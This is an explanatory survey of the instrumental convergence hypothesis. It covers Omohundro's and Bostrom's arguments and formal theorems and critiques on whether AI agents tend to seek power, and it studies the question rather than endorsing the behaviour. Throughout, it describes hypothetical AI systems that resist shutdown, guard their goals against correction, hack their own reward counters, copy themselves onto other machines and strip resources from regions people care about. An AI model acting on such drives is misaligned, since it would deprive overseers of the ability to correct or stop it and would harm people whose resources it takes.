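# Convergent instrumental goals: whether advanced intelligences can be predicted to seek power and create successors

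## What is the convergence hypothesis?

The convergence hypothesis, which philosophers also call the instrumental convergence thesis, is the claim that intelligent agents with very different aims will adopt many of the same means, chiefly ones that increase their power. Imagine one agent that wants only paperclips, another that wants proofs of new theorems, and a third that wants a healthy forest. They would disagree about almost everything the world should contain, but each would need energy, whether for factories, computers, or pumps to water saplings in a drought. More computing power would help each of them plan, and more time would help each of them finish. If the hypothesis is right, someone who knew that one of these agents was at work, but not which, could still make a fair guess at what it would try to get first.

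Most of the literature is about artificial intelligence, because that is where people expect powerful agents with unfamiliar aims to appear. But the reasoning applies to anything that chooses means to suit its ends. Stating it carefully requires a few definitions.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". In this debate, the word has little to do with wisdom or good character. A final goal is what an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues to achieve something else. For the third agent, the forest is a final goal and the pump is an instrumental one. An instrumental goal is convergent if it serves a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Power is an agent's ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, so money, energy, knowledge and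 allies can all be forms of it. Formal work on the subject uses a narrower definition. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains, the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as its average value across many reward functions, or rules for scoring outcomes, and their proofs concern power in that sense.

Many of the arguments also lean on expected utility. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number that measures how much the agent values it. To find the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action, and add up the results:

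EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose the paperclip agent has a plan with a 50% chance of yielding 1,000 paperclips and a 50% chance of yielding none, so the plan is worth an expected 500 paperclips. If a second generator would raise the chance of success to 80%, the plan would be worth 800. The generator is then worth 300 paperclips to the agent, even though the agent does not value generators for their own sake. But if building the generator would use up enough steel to make 400 paperclips, the agent should not build it. The forest agent can do the same calculation in hectares.

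### Omohundro's drives

The idea that scarcity makes minds alike is older than the convergence hypothesis. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued that humans and aliens could talk to each other because all problem-solvers face the same limits of space, time and materials. Evolution would therefore lead intelligent aliens to many of our own mental tools, such as subgoals, memories, plans and ways of rationing scarce resources. He called his arguments "very weak" and allowed that they might hold only for early stages of mental evolution, while beings still worry about survival and control of the physical world. Minsky did not argue that aliens would seize power or resources, only that they would develop similar concepts and methods, but later arguments for the hypothesis rely on his premise about limits.

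In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, even if their designers gave them harmless goals. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. His reasoning is easiest to follow in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute version he gave in Memphis in March 2008. He calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system works internally.

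Such a system has reason to improve itself, because more efficient algorithms would help it achieve its goal from then on. But an edit that subtly changed its goals would make all its later actions serve its current goals less well, so it also has reason to make those goals explicit and to study its own workings before altering them. Omohundro doubted that barriers to self-modification would last long. A system unwilling to edit its own code might build "proxy agents" to run the modified computations.

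A self-improving system also has a reason to become more rational. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles indefinitely, wasting time and fuel. The expected utility theorem, which dates to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s, shows more generally that an agent can suffer losses of this kind if its choices fit no utility function and no consistent set of probabilities. Markets and natural selection create pressure to fix only those irrationalities that some rival has already found. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to look for the others and remove them when doing so didn't take too many resources.

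An agent that maximizes its present utility function also has reason to protect that function. If an arsonist changed a book-loving agent so that it wanted to burn books, it would work against everything it had valued. An agent also has reason to protect its way of measuring success. If the chess robot's goal were to make its internal counter of wins as large as possible, it could raise the counter without playing chess. A robot that cared about actual games would treat this shortcut as a fault. It would also have reason to resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while it is off. Almost every goal takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), so the robot has reason to acquire more of these, and its love of chess gives it no reason to care who owned them before.

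The hypothesis depends less on the theorem than the order of presentation suggests. Bostrom points out that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker or refuses to bet, and that removing every incoherence takes effort. So the claim that advanced systems will approach perfect economic rationality seems weak. But the arguments about the off switch and energy assume only that an agent is reasonably good at seeing what would help it achieve its goals.

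Omohundro defines drives as tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted", which is a large exception. A robot that valued both human life and chess would weigh one against the other. Some goals would produce no such drives. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible.

### Bostrom's five categories

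Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, adopted the underlying idea but dropped the word "drive" because he thought it suggested an inner urge. He noted that people have no drive to file tax returns, yet filing is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with many other goals. His own list has five categories, and he describes limits to each.

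The first convergent goal is self-preservation. In many situations, an agent with a goal for the future can do more to achieve it if the agent continues to exist. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The agent need not fear death or value its life for its own sake. Bostrom claims only that it would care about survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions.

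Bostrom considers goal preservation, which he calls goal-content integrity, more fundamental than survival. An agent's present goals are more likely to be achieved if the agent still holds them later. For software that can switch bodies or copy itself exactly, the survival of a particular body may hardly matter, as long as something continues to pursue its goals. The argument covers only final goals, since any sensible agent revises its subgoals as it learns. An agent might still have reasons to change its final goals. It might adopt keeping promises as a final goal, and let others verify the change, because nobody would trade with it otherwise. It might change because others have preferences about what it values, or because it wants to become a different kind of agent. It might also delete a part of its utility function that is unlikely ever to be useful enough to justify the storage it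 takes up.

An agent may seek cognitive enhancement because better reasoning leads to better decisions, as information often does. But an agent with access to reliable experts may not need much knowledge of its own. Bostrom uses the sea squirt as an example of an organism losing cognitive capacity it no longer needs. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life and digests part of its brain. He expects a very strong interest in enhancement in the special case where an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence, which would let it shape the whole future as it prefers.

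Better technology lets an agent turn given inputs into more of what it values. But developing and learning it takes time and resources, and in some social settings it can work against an agent's interests. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanized looms, for example, may have understood their interests well. Bostrom thinks the case for seeking better technology is clearer for a singleton, a single decision-maker with no effective rival. Even so, a singleton that doubted its own stability could have good reason not to develop weapons or tools that would help a rebellion.

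Bostrom's boldest claim concerns the last category, resources. He argues that even a superintelligence with no rivals to impress or fend off would have reason to keep acquiring them, because mature technology would let it use matter and energy for almost any goal and get more of both with little effort. It would need to build and launch only one successful von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from the material it finds, to begin settling much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter for defenses, or for computers to plan the best use of that planet. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made 32.

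Bostrom says that last example holds only if the agent can acquire the extra resources without giving up anything relevant to its goals, and has nothing better to do. The argument weakens where resources are hard to obtain or competitors have already taken them. He also admits that nobody fully understands how it changes for a superintelligence that suspects others like it may exist. His picture of unlimited expansion therefore describes a technologically mature singleton, and we can infer much less from it about an ordinary agent among equals.

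### Why final goals leave so much open

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent could be far more intelligent than any human and care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. If intelligence instead brought good values with it, we could predict what a very intelligent agent would do by asking what is worth doing, and the convergence hypothesis would matter little.

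The obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and feel moved to do it. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) probes the theory from four directions, one of which is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Bostrom's reply relies on his narrow definition of intelligence. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. We may call him irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Similarly, an agent could have every instrumental skill and lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts.

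The reply works, but it only supports a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It leaves open which of them anyone is likely to build or meet. Bostrom accepts this limit, and he also grants some exceptions to the claim about what is possible. For example, a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and was able to change itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

Nick Bostrom sees three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will do. If competent designers gave it a goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If its makers copied it from a human brain, we can expect it to keep some human motives. If we know neither its design nor its ancestry, we can still ask which means would serve most of the goals it might have. The hypothesis matters so much because only this last method works for a wholly unknown agent. The method should also work better for more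 intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

Even if everything so far is correct, the method supports only limited predictions. Bostrom says that we can expect the agent to pursue the shared instrumental goals, but that it may do so in ways that would never occur to us. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more guarded. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but thinks the claim may have limited use for prediction.

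### Helping a goal and pursuing it

Bostrom's statement of the thesis makes two claims, joined by the word "implying". The first is that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates and names the two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would help to achieve most final goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.

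The philosopher David Thorstad uses money as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization is a claim about individual goals, while Goal Pursuit is about whole agents. An agent usually has several goals, some of which may rule out the means that would best serve the others.

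Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments strongly support Goal Realization, because more energy or a longer working life would probably help with most ambitious projects. Their arguments for Goal Pursuit work best when the agent resembles the chess robot, which has one goal and no other values to weigh against it. They are less conclusive the more an agent's values resemble Thorstad's. The further claim that agents who pursue power will become common depends on who makes agents and which agents last, as well as on what each agent chooses.

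### Making other agents

Whether the same reasoning predicts that an advanced agent will make more agents may depend on the kind of agent it makes. There are at least four kinds.

Copies, delegates and improved replacements are all successors, agents that another agent makes to carry on or take over its work. A copy has its maker's design and final goals. A delegate works for its maker's goals but may have quite a different design, and it may serve those goals without sharing them, as a hired lawyer does. An improved replacement takes over the work with greater abilities, and a self-improving system that rewrites itself thoroughly enough has in effect made one. A successor's goal fidelity is the degree to which it pursues its maker's final goals. An independent creator, such as a grown-up child with children of her own, has its own final goals and can make new agents or worlds in turn, so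 it need not carry on anybody's work. These kinds can overlap. For example, a von Neumann probe is a delegate that makes copies.

Neither of Omohundro's two founding lists of drives includes reproduction. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) names four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) proposes six, by the count in AI researcher Mark Waser's *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014), and the abstract of the 2008 paper does not name reproduction as a drive. Omohundro does, however, include copying in his account of how an AI would act on its drives. In the Memphis talk, he warns that the chess robot will try to break into other machines and copy itself.

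Five years later, Omohundro gave replication more prominence. The abstract of *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2013) lists it with self-protection, resource acquisition and efficiency as a universal drive. But in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), an essay partly excerpted from that paper, he discusses it under self-protection. A system can guard against destruction by making copies of itself, or proxy agents that promote its goals, and spreading them out so that no single accident destroys them all. He writes that whether many copies would also achieve more than a single system depends on exactly how its goals are formulated. He adds that each copy would usually still try to preserve itself, since it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

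Bostrom's five categories do not include reproduction either. He mentions exact duplicates when explaining why a software agent might care little about the survival of one particular body, and self-replicating probes as a way to collect resources with little effort. Waser's own list of instrumental subgoals does include reproduction, together with community, but he offers the list as the source of human values, virtues and sins. Humans descend from a long line of creatures that reproduced, so human values are poor evidence about an agent without that history.

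Omohundro and Bostrom treat making agents mostly as a means to other goals on their lists, with copies made for safety and probes sent out for matter and energy. If an agent could get the same safety from a thicker wall, or the same matter from machines that do not reproduce, these arguments would give it no reason to make another agent.

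## Has it been proved that most goals favour power?

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to outcome A, or stay on, which lets it bring about B, C or D, whichever it prefers. We know only that the agent ranks the four outcomes, with no ties. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings. A comes first in six of them. In the other 18, or 3/4 of the total, the agent has to stay on to get its favorite outcome.

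We can get the same answer without listing the rankings. If we swap A with B in any ranking that has A at the top, B moves to the top, and an agent that had reason to shut down now has reason to stay on. Swapping A with C or D does the same. Each ranking that favors shutdown therefore has three partners that favor staying on, and no two shutdown rankings share a partner. Three of the four best-known theorems on power-seeking are elaborate versions of this swap.

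The count of rankings yields a probability only once we decide how likely each ranking is. The figure of 3/4 comes from treating all 24 as equally likely. Suppose the agent's designers wanted it to prefer shutting down, and made each ranking with A at the top k times as likely as each of the others. The chance that the agent does best by staying on is then 18/(18 + 6k), or 3/(3 + k). If k is 3, the chance falls to 1/2, and if k is 27, it falls to 1/10. With n outcomes behind staying on instead of three, the chance is n/(n + k). Adding outcomes raises the chance, unless k also grows.

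We also had to decide what counts as one outcome. If the agent can shut down with its warning light red, amber or green, we could count three shutdown outcomes instead of one. That would make three outcomes on each side and lower the share of rankings that favour staying on to 1/2, even though the agent would have no new reason to shut down.

### Taking resources from a region

The oldest of the four results does not count goals at all. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, take an agent with one fixed goal and ask when that goal gives it reason to strip a part of the universe of resources. They divide the universe into a finite number of regions. Region i is in some state s_i, and a function U_i scores that state. The agent's utility is the sum of the regional scores at the end:

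U = Σ U_i(s_i)

At each step, the agent divides its resources, which can be energy, matter or technology, among the regions and acts in each one. Its possible actions in a region depend on the resources it sends there. The model doesn't define power separately, but resources serve as power because they make more actions possible and never leave the agent worse off, since it can leave them unused. The agent is an ideal maximizer that finds and carries out the best feasible strategy.

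Their central idea is a "cheap lunch", a course of action in one region, such as building solar panels, that returns everything the agent invests there and at some point yields something extra. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, so that U_i is the same whatever happens there, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that the agent's best strategy leaves spare. The first theorem shows that at least one optimal strategy then takes resources from the region, though the agent might do just as well without taking them. The second theorem shows that every optimal strategy takes resources from the region if the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could with nothing from the region.

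The third theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. Let Δ be the largest difference that the region's state could make to the agent's utility. If using the region's resources elsewhere would gain the agent more than Δ, every optimal strategy still takes resources from the region. Suppose the agent could achieve 100 units of utility elsewhere without those resources and 130 with them. The gain is 30, so the agent will take them if Δ is 20, but the theorem doesn't settle whether it will if Δ is 50.

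In their toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a string of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others. If one region has no weight, and the others start with at least m 0s between them, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits or all but one. If the region has some weight, the agent either burns its bits or sets them to 1, and still leaves at most one 0 there, so inhabitants who liked 0s would lose out in both cases.

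Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the results about indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising. He gives the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. For agents that do care, he points out that the designers would presumably choose the weights. If they gave the human region a high weight, the same theorems would imply that the agent moves resources into it.

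The Bit Universe gives part of an answer. A higher weight makes the agent work harder on the region, but it still judges the results by its own standard, which doesn't help inhabitants who want 0s. The designers would have to get the scoring function U_i right as well as its weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this would be hard, because human preferences are complicated and the agent's are independent of them. Thorstad replies that their theorems support neither claim, and he is right about that, because both are empirical claims about how people build agents.

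He also suggests some simple safeguards. For example, the agent could estimate the probability that humans would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by that probability. Such an agent would fall outside the model because its utility would no longer be a sum of scores for the final states of regions, so the theorems don't show whether the safeguard would work. A capable maximizer might look for acts for which this estimate is too high, but showing that would require a separate argument.

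Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other limits. Real agents cannot search every strategy. The model also places the agent outside the world it acts on, so it can represent the agent's death only crudely, such as by the loss of all useful actions. And to conclude that a superintelligent machine would not leave Earth alone, they need to assume that stripping the planet would gain the machine more resources than it used. They note that each square meter of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter on it hold about ten times as much chemical energy. This makes the assumption plausible, if nothing in the machine's goals weighed against stripping the planet.

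### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) do count goals in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, presented at a conference in 2021. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). The world has a finite set of states. In each state, the agent picks an action, and only the current state and that action determine the next state, or the odds of each possible next state. A reward function R gives each state a number. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy gives the largest possible expected total of discounted reward. V*_R(s, γ) is that largest total for an agent that starts in state s.

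We can now write out their definition of power, which is a state's average value across many reward functions for an agent that acts optimally:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

D is a probability distribution over reward functions, and E is the average over functions drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control where it already is, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A state the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

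One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. By this definition, an agent can seek power just by declining to switch itself off, even if it gains no influence over anybody.

Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function and reassigning its rewards to the states in every possible way, just as we swapped A with B. They call the resulting collection the function's orbit. One action tends to be optimal over another if, in every orbit, at least as many functions favour the first action as favour the second. "Most" can therefore mean a tie, though they also state conditions under which more functions favour the first action in at least one orbit.

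The first group of results holds for every value of γ. If the options from one state include a relabeled copy of the options from another, the first state has at least as much power under most reward functions. If one action opens up a copy of everything that another opens up, and the agent can't reach those states any other way, the first action tends to be optimal. These results depend on exact copies, which real environments seldom contain.

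The second group needs less symmetry but applies only when γ is 1, meaning that the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Such an agent tends to end up where there are more states, or cycles of states, to settle in, and tends not to settle in any particular one if others are available. Models often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so an agent that could settle in several other states or cycles tends to avoid shutdown altogether.

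Options are more useful to an agent that discounts future reward less. Suppose that staying on first takes our agent through a corridor, from which it can go to B, C or D and remain there. If γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state, so it compares A with the corridor, and half of the permutations favor each. As γ approaches 1, the one step in the corridor hardly counts, and the agent compares A with the best of B, C and D. The share of permutations that favor staying on then rises to 3/4.

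It is also not true by definition that optimal policies seek power. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with power 2/3. With random rewards, going north is optimal only a third of the time. Power measures the average reward the agent could collect from a state, not how often an action is optimal, so the action that leads to more power can be optimal less often.

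### What permuted goals tell us about an agent

An agent acts on the values it actually has, so one that values shutdown most will shut down, however many permutations of those values favor staying on. Thorstad makes this objection in his 2026 paper, where he calls permuted values motivationally inert. The number of permutations that favor staying on might still be evidence about which agents we could easily have ended up with. On that reading, an agent that prefers shutdown does so by luck, because a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it one of those permutations instead.

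Thorstad thinks this is implausible for any agent that learns its values reasonably well. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmailing her and murdering her as options, most permutations of his values favor a crime, and with enough added crimes, nearly all permutations would. But the number of crimes he could commit has little effect on how likely he was to grow up a criminal. Each new crime raises n in the formula n/(n + k), but his upbringing and moral sense rule out that crime too, so k also rises.

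The dispute is therefore about k, and counting cannot settle it. Turner and colleagues had conceded much of this, noting that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to specify one that does not encourage bad forms of power-seeking. That may well be true, but it is a claim about engineering, and the theorems do not depend on it.

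One of Thorstad's objections concerns how the model divides up outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move freely between harmless activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland.

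We could accept that conclusion, but then we could remedy the danger simply by offering agents a Dreamland. Or we could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all those states are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with the second response, but it gives up the method of counting states. If a thousand ways of counting sheep should be treated as one state, we need to know which differences between states an agent cares about, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

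This seems to me his strongest objection, although it does not show that agents would accept shutdown. If counting states is a poor guide to what trained agents value, we have no more reason to rely on Dreamland as a remedy than to believe in the original threat.

He also doubts that the theorems are about the kind of power that worries people. An agent that puts itself in the best position to save the whales or drink green tea seeks power in the formal sense. So does an agent that considers shutdown best and shuts itself down, if the distribution D reflects that preference. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents when γ is close to 1. They write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others.

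### Agents that do not optimize

No practical agent follows an optimal policy in a complicated world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument does not require an optimal policy. The paper considers any decision rule with an adjustable setting, θ (theta), such as a utility function. Let A now be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. The rule is retargetable from A to B if permuting settings that favor A can turn them into settings that favor B.

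More exactly, suppose that for each setting that favors A there are n permutations that make the rule favor B. Each permuted setting must be one that the rule allows, and no two of them may coincide. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A. Leaving aside ties, the share that favors B is at least

n/(n + 1)

Our first example has three such swaps, and 3/(3 + 1) is the 3/4 we started with.

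In their main illustration, the game character Pac-Man can go left and die at the hands of a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Any utility setting that favors death can be turned into one that favors survival in two ways, by swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or with the apple's. At least 2/3 of the settings that are not tied therefore favor survival. This holds whether the character maximizes utility, picks better outcomes more often than worse ones, or satisfices, meaning it chooses at random among outcomes that are good enough. The guarantee can be weak, however. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3, the satisficer is certain to survive in two of the six permutations, and in the other four it is as likely to choose the ghost as a fruit.

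The theorem even covers an agent that tries to minimize its utility, and one that ignores its utility function and picks one of the three outcomes at random. This generality makes the result more robust, but it also changes what the result is about. The random chooser survives two times in three because two of the three outcomes involve survival, not because survival is useful to it. The convergence hypothesis is about agents that see what would help them and act on it. A theorem that holds equally well for agents that don't reason this way cannot be evidence that such reasoning leads to power.

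It also matters whether the setting scores actions or outcomes, as Turner and Tadepalli show with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that all of them except climbing down the ladder are fatal. If the setting scores actions, the agent tends to choose a fatal one, because four of the five are fatal. If it scores the outcomes that follow, the agent tends to climb down, because most of those outcomes lie beyond the ladder. So the theorem predicts survival only for an agent whose choices depend on consequences.

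In the same game, an early deep-learning system called DQN explored too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of reward for the items in the game could have retargeted it to the rooms beyond. Go-Explore, a later system, explores much more of the game and probably could be retargeted this way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that for most reward settings such methods will eventually train agents that seek power in the real world. This also assumes that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent. Thorstad objects that the assumption goes well beyond the formal results. Turner and Tadepalli themselves present it as speculation, and they warn in a footnote that training with a reward function need not produce an agent that aims to maximize that reward.

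### Trained agents in new situations

Training shapes an agent's goals, so we shouldn't expect them to look like a random draw from all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) accept this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They ask which goals are compatible with an agent's training, meaning the reward functions for which its behavior in training was optimal. Usually many goals are compatible. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end both fit that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

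Krakovna and Kramar suppose that the trained agent reaches a state it has never seen, where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state that was also absent from training. Since training included none of these states, a goal that is compatible with the training remains compatible when their rewards are permuted.

The proof again swaps rewards. Let r_off be the reward for the shutdown state, which the agent collects only once, and let r_on be the reward for some other state that it can keep revisiting. Let v be the expected number of visits to that other state, with later visits discounted, which is greater than 1 if γ is high enough. For shutting down to be optimal, r_off must be at least v × r_on, so r_off must be the larger reward. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth r_on and carrying on is worth at least v × r_off, so the agent does better by carrying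 on. If there are n states that it could revisit often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is again 3/4 when n is 3.

Two assumptions in the model favour this answer. First, the agent collects the reward for being shut down only once, whereas in the model of Turner and colleagues it keeps collecting that reward for as long as it stays shut down. Second, all rewards are zero or more, so carrying on can never be worse than getting nothing. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent that receives negative rewards for its work, which might prefer shutdown.

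The crucial assumption is that the agent's goal is drawn at random from the training-compatible set, with every goal equally likely. The theorem also requires that the agent cannot reach any training state from the new one. Together these assumptions mean that training fixes the set of compatible goals but has no other influence on what the agent values in unfamiliar situations. CoinRun suggests that training does have more influence, because the agent's goal carried over wrongly but not at random. The agent kept pursuing something that had led to reward in training. Thorstad's point about moral learning also applies here. An agent that has learned to help old ladies in a thousand towns is likely to help them in the next one, even though robbing them there would be compatible with its training. Krakovna and Kramar state these assumptions openly and hope that later work will relax them.

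### What the theorems prove

Nobody has proved that real agents will mostly have goals that favor power. The counting theorems show that if a decision rule responds to goals in a suitably symmetrical way, and one choice can lead to more possible outcomes than another, then at least as many permuted goals favor the first choice as the second. Where n distinct swaps are available, at least n times as many do. If we also assume that permuted goals are equally likely, and ignore ties, the probability that a goal favors the first choice is at least n/(n + 1). Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't need that assumption, because their result concerns one goal at a time, but it applies only when the resources take little to acquire and the gain outweighs whatever the agent cares about in the region.

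More recent work covers a wider range of settings but still depends on this condition. Tarsney proves results for any finite decision tree and any utility function over its final outcomes, but he too assumes a distribution that treats all outcomes alike. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the results of the earlier theorems as tendencies across the space of possible goals, not "facts about any fixed agent".

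So the theorems support a version of Goal Realization for worlds with the right structure. To establish Goal Pursuit and predict what agents will choose, we also need to know how agents acquire their goals.

None of the four models includes making another agent as a distinct kind of action. We could describe a loyal copy as a resource, or as a step into a state with more options, and the theorems might then favour making one. But a successor with its own goals could take options away from its maker, and the same theorems could then count against making it.

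## How much can we predict about an agent whose goals we do not know?

We can use the power-seeking theorems to predict an agent's behavior only if we add some account of how it acquired its goals. Suppose we know that an agent is good at choosing means to its goals, but know nothing about its design, training or ancestry. Two philosophers have worked out what we could still say about its choices. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), concludes that the convergence hypothesis contains some truth but is mostly false. Tarsney aims to show that part of it is true. Their theorems are compatible, and much of the difference between them comes from how each interprets "knowing nothing".

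### Drawing desires at random

Gallow starts with a finite list of ways the world could turn out, which he calls worlds. A function D scores how well each world satisfies the agent's desires, and the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Each world includes the agent's own acts, because the agent may care about those too. For example, an agent that loves calculating the digits of π might prefer not to stop calculating in order to turn humanity into raw material.

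He then draws the values of D at random, under three conditions. Every world has the same average value. A world's value is as likely to fall a certain distance above that average as the same distance below it. And knowing how much the agent likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes another. For some results he also assumes that every world's value is drawn from the same bell curve.

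He sets a low bar for convergence. When the agent has n acts to choose from, an act counts as convergent if the agent has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it. With ten acts, an 11% chance would be enough.

His question is about Goal Pursuit, not Goal Realization, so the downsides of getting something matter. Some people have argued that getting power and resources would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for us. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides will be small is already assuming something about its desires. That seems a little too quick to me, because a more capable agent is also less likely to fail, which makes an attempt more attractive to any agent that would rather succeed.

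### Three biases and their size

If the agent has only two acts to choose from, A and B, it is equally likely to prefer either. For any set of desires that favors A, we can reflect the value of every world about the average, so that good worlds become bad and vice versa. The reflected desires favor B by the same amount and are just as likely.

When an agent has three or more acts to choose from, it is more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. A gamble over many worlds mixes some the agent likes with some it dislikes, so most agents will find it middling. A sure thing may be something the agent loves or hates, so it is more often the best option and also more often the worst. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by taking the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. This is 1 for a sure thing, 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.41 for the roll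 of a die.

The effect can be small. In his illustration with three acts, the agent has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable act, a 33% chance of choosing the next and a 29% chance of choosing the least predictable. He also proves that in a single choice among n acts, each has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being chosen. For three acts this is 25%, so none can have more than a 50% chance.

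The agent also tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose it is offered one prize a day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. If it is equally likely to prefer any of the prizes, it will wait on the first day with probability 9/10, because nine of the ten prizes come later. The same reasoning gave a 3/4 chance of staying on when three of four outcomes required it. The agent has this bias whether it commits to a whole plan at the start or decides afresh each day while predicting its own later choices.

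Lastly, the agent tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it will later choose between a and b, and could first change its desires so that it would certainly choose a. If it keeps its desires, it can get whichever it now prefers of two worlds, "keep and get a" and "keep and get b", while changing them leaves only "change and get a". If the values it now assigns to these three worlds all come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three.

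Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but other philosophers reject it. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has abandoned a goal is no longer failing to pursue any goal it has. This counts against the claim that dropping a goal is always a mistake. It is weaker against Gallow's example, because that agent chooses while it still has its old desires and can compare the results by them.

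### Do these biases amount to seeking power?

Gallow thinks that a bias toward leaving less to chance and having more choices later does not generally favor enhancing one's intelligence or getting rid of humans. An agent can't easily foresee what it will choose after making itself more intelligent, so cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance. A world without humans might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they responded. It is also unclear whether their absence would give the agent more choices to make, since other agents often force us to make decisions. Even if an action is more likely than the alternatives, it can still be very unlikely. For example, someone picking a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

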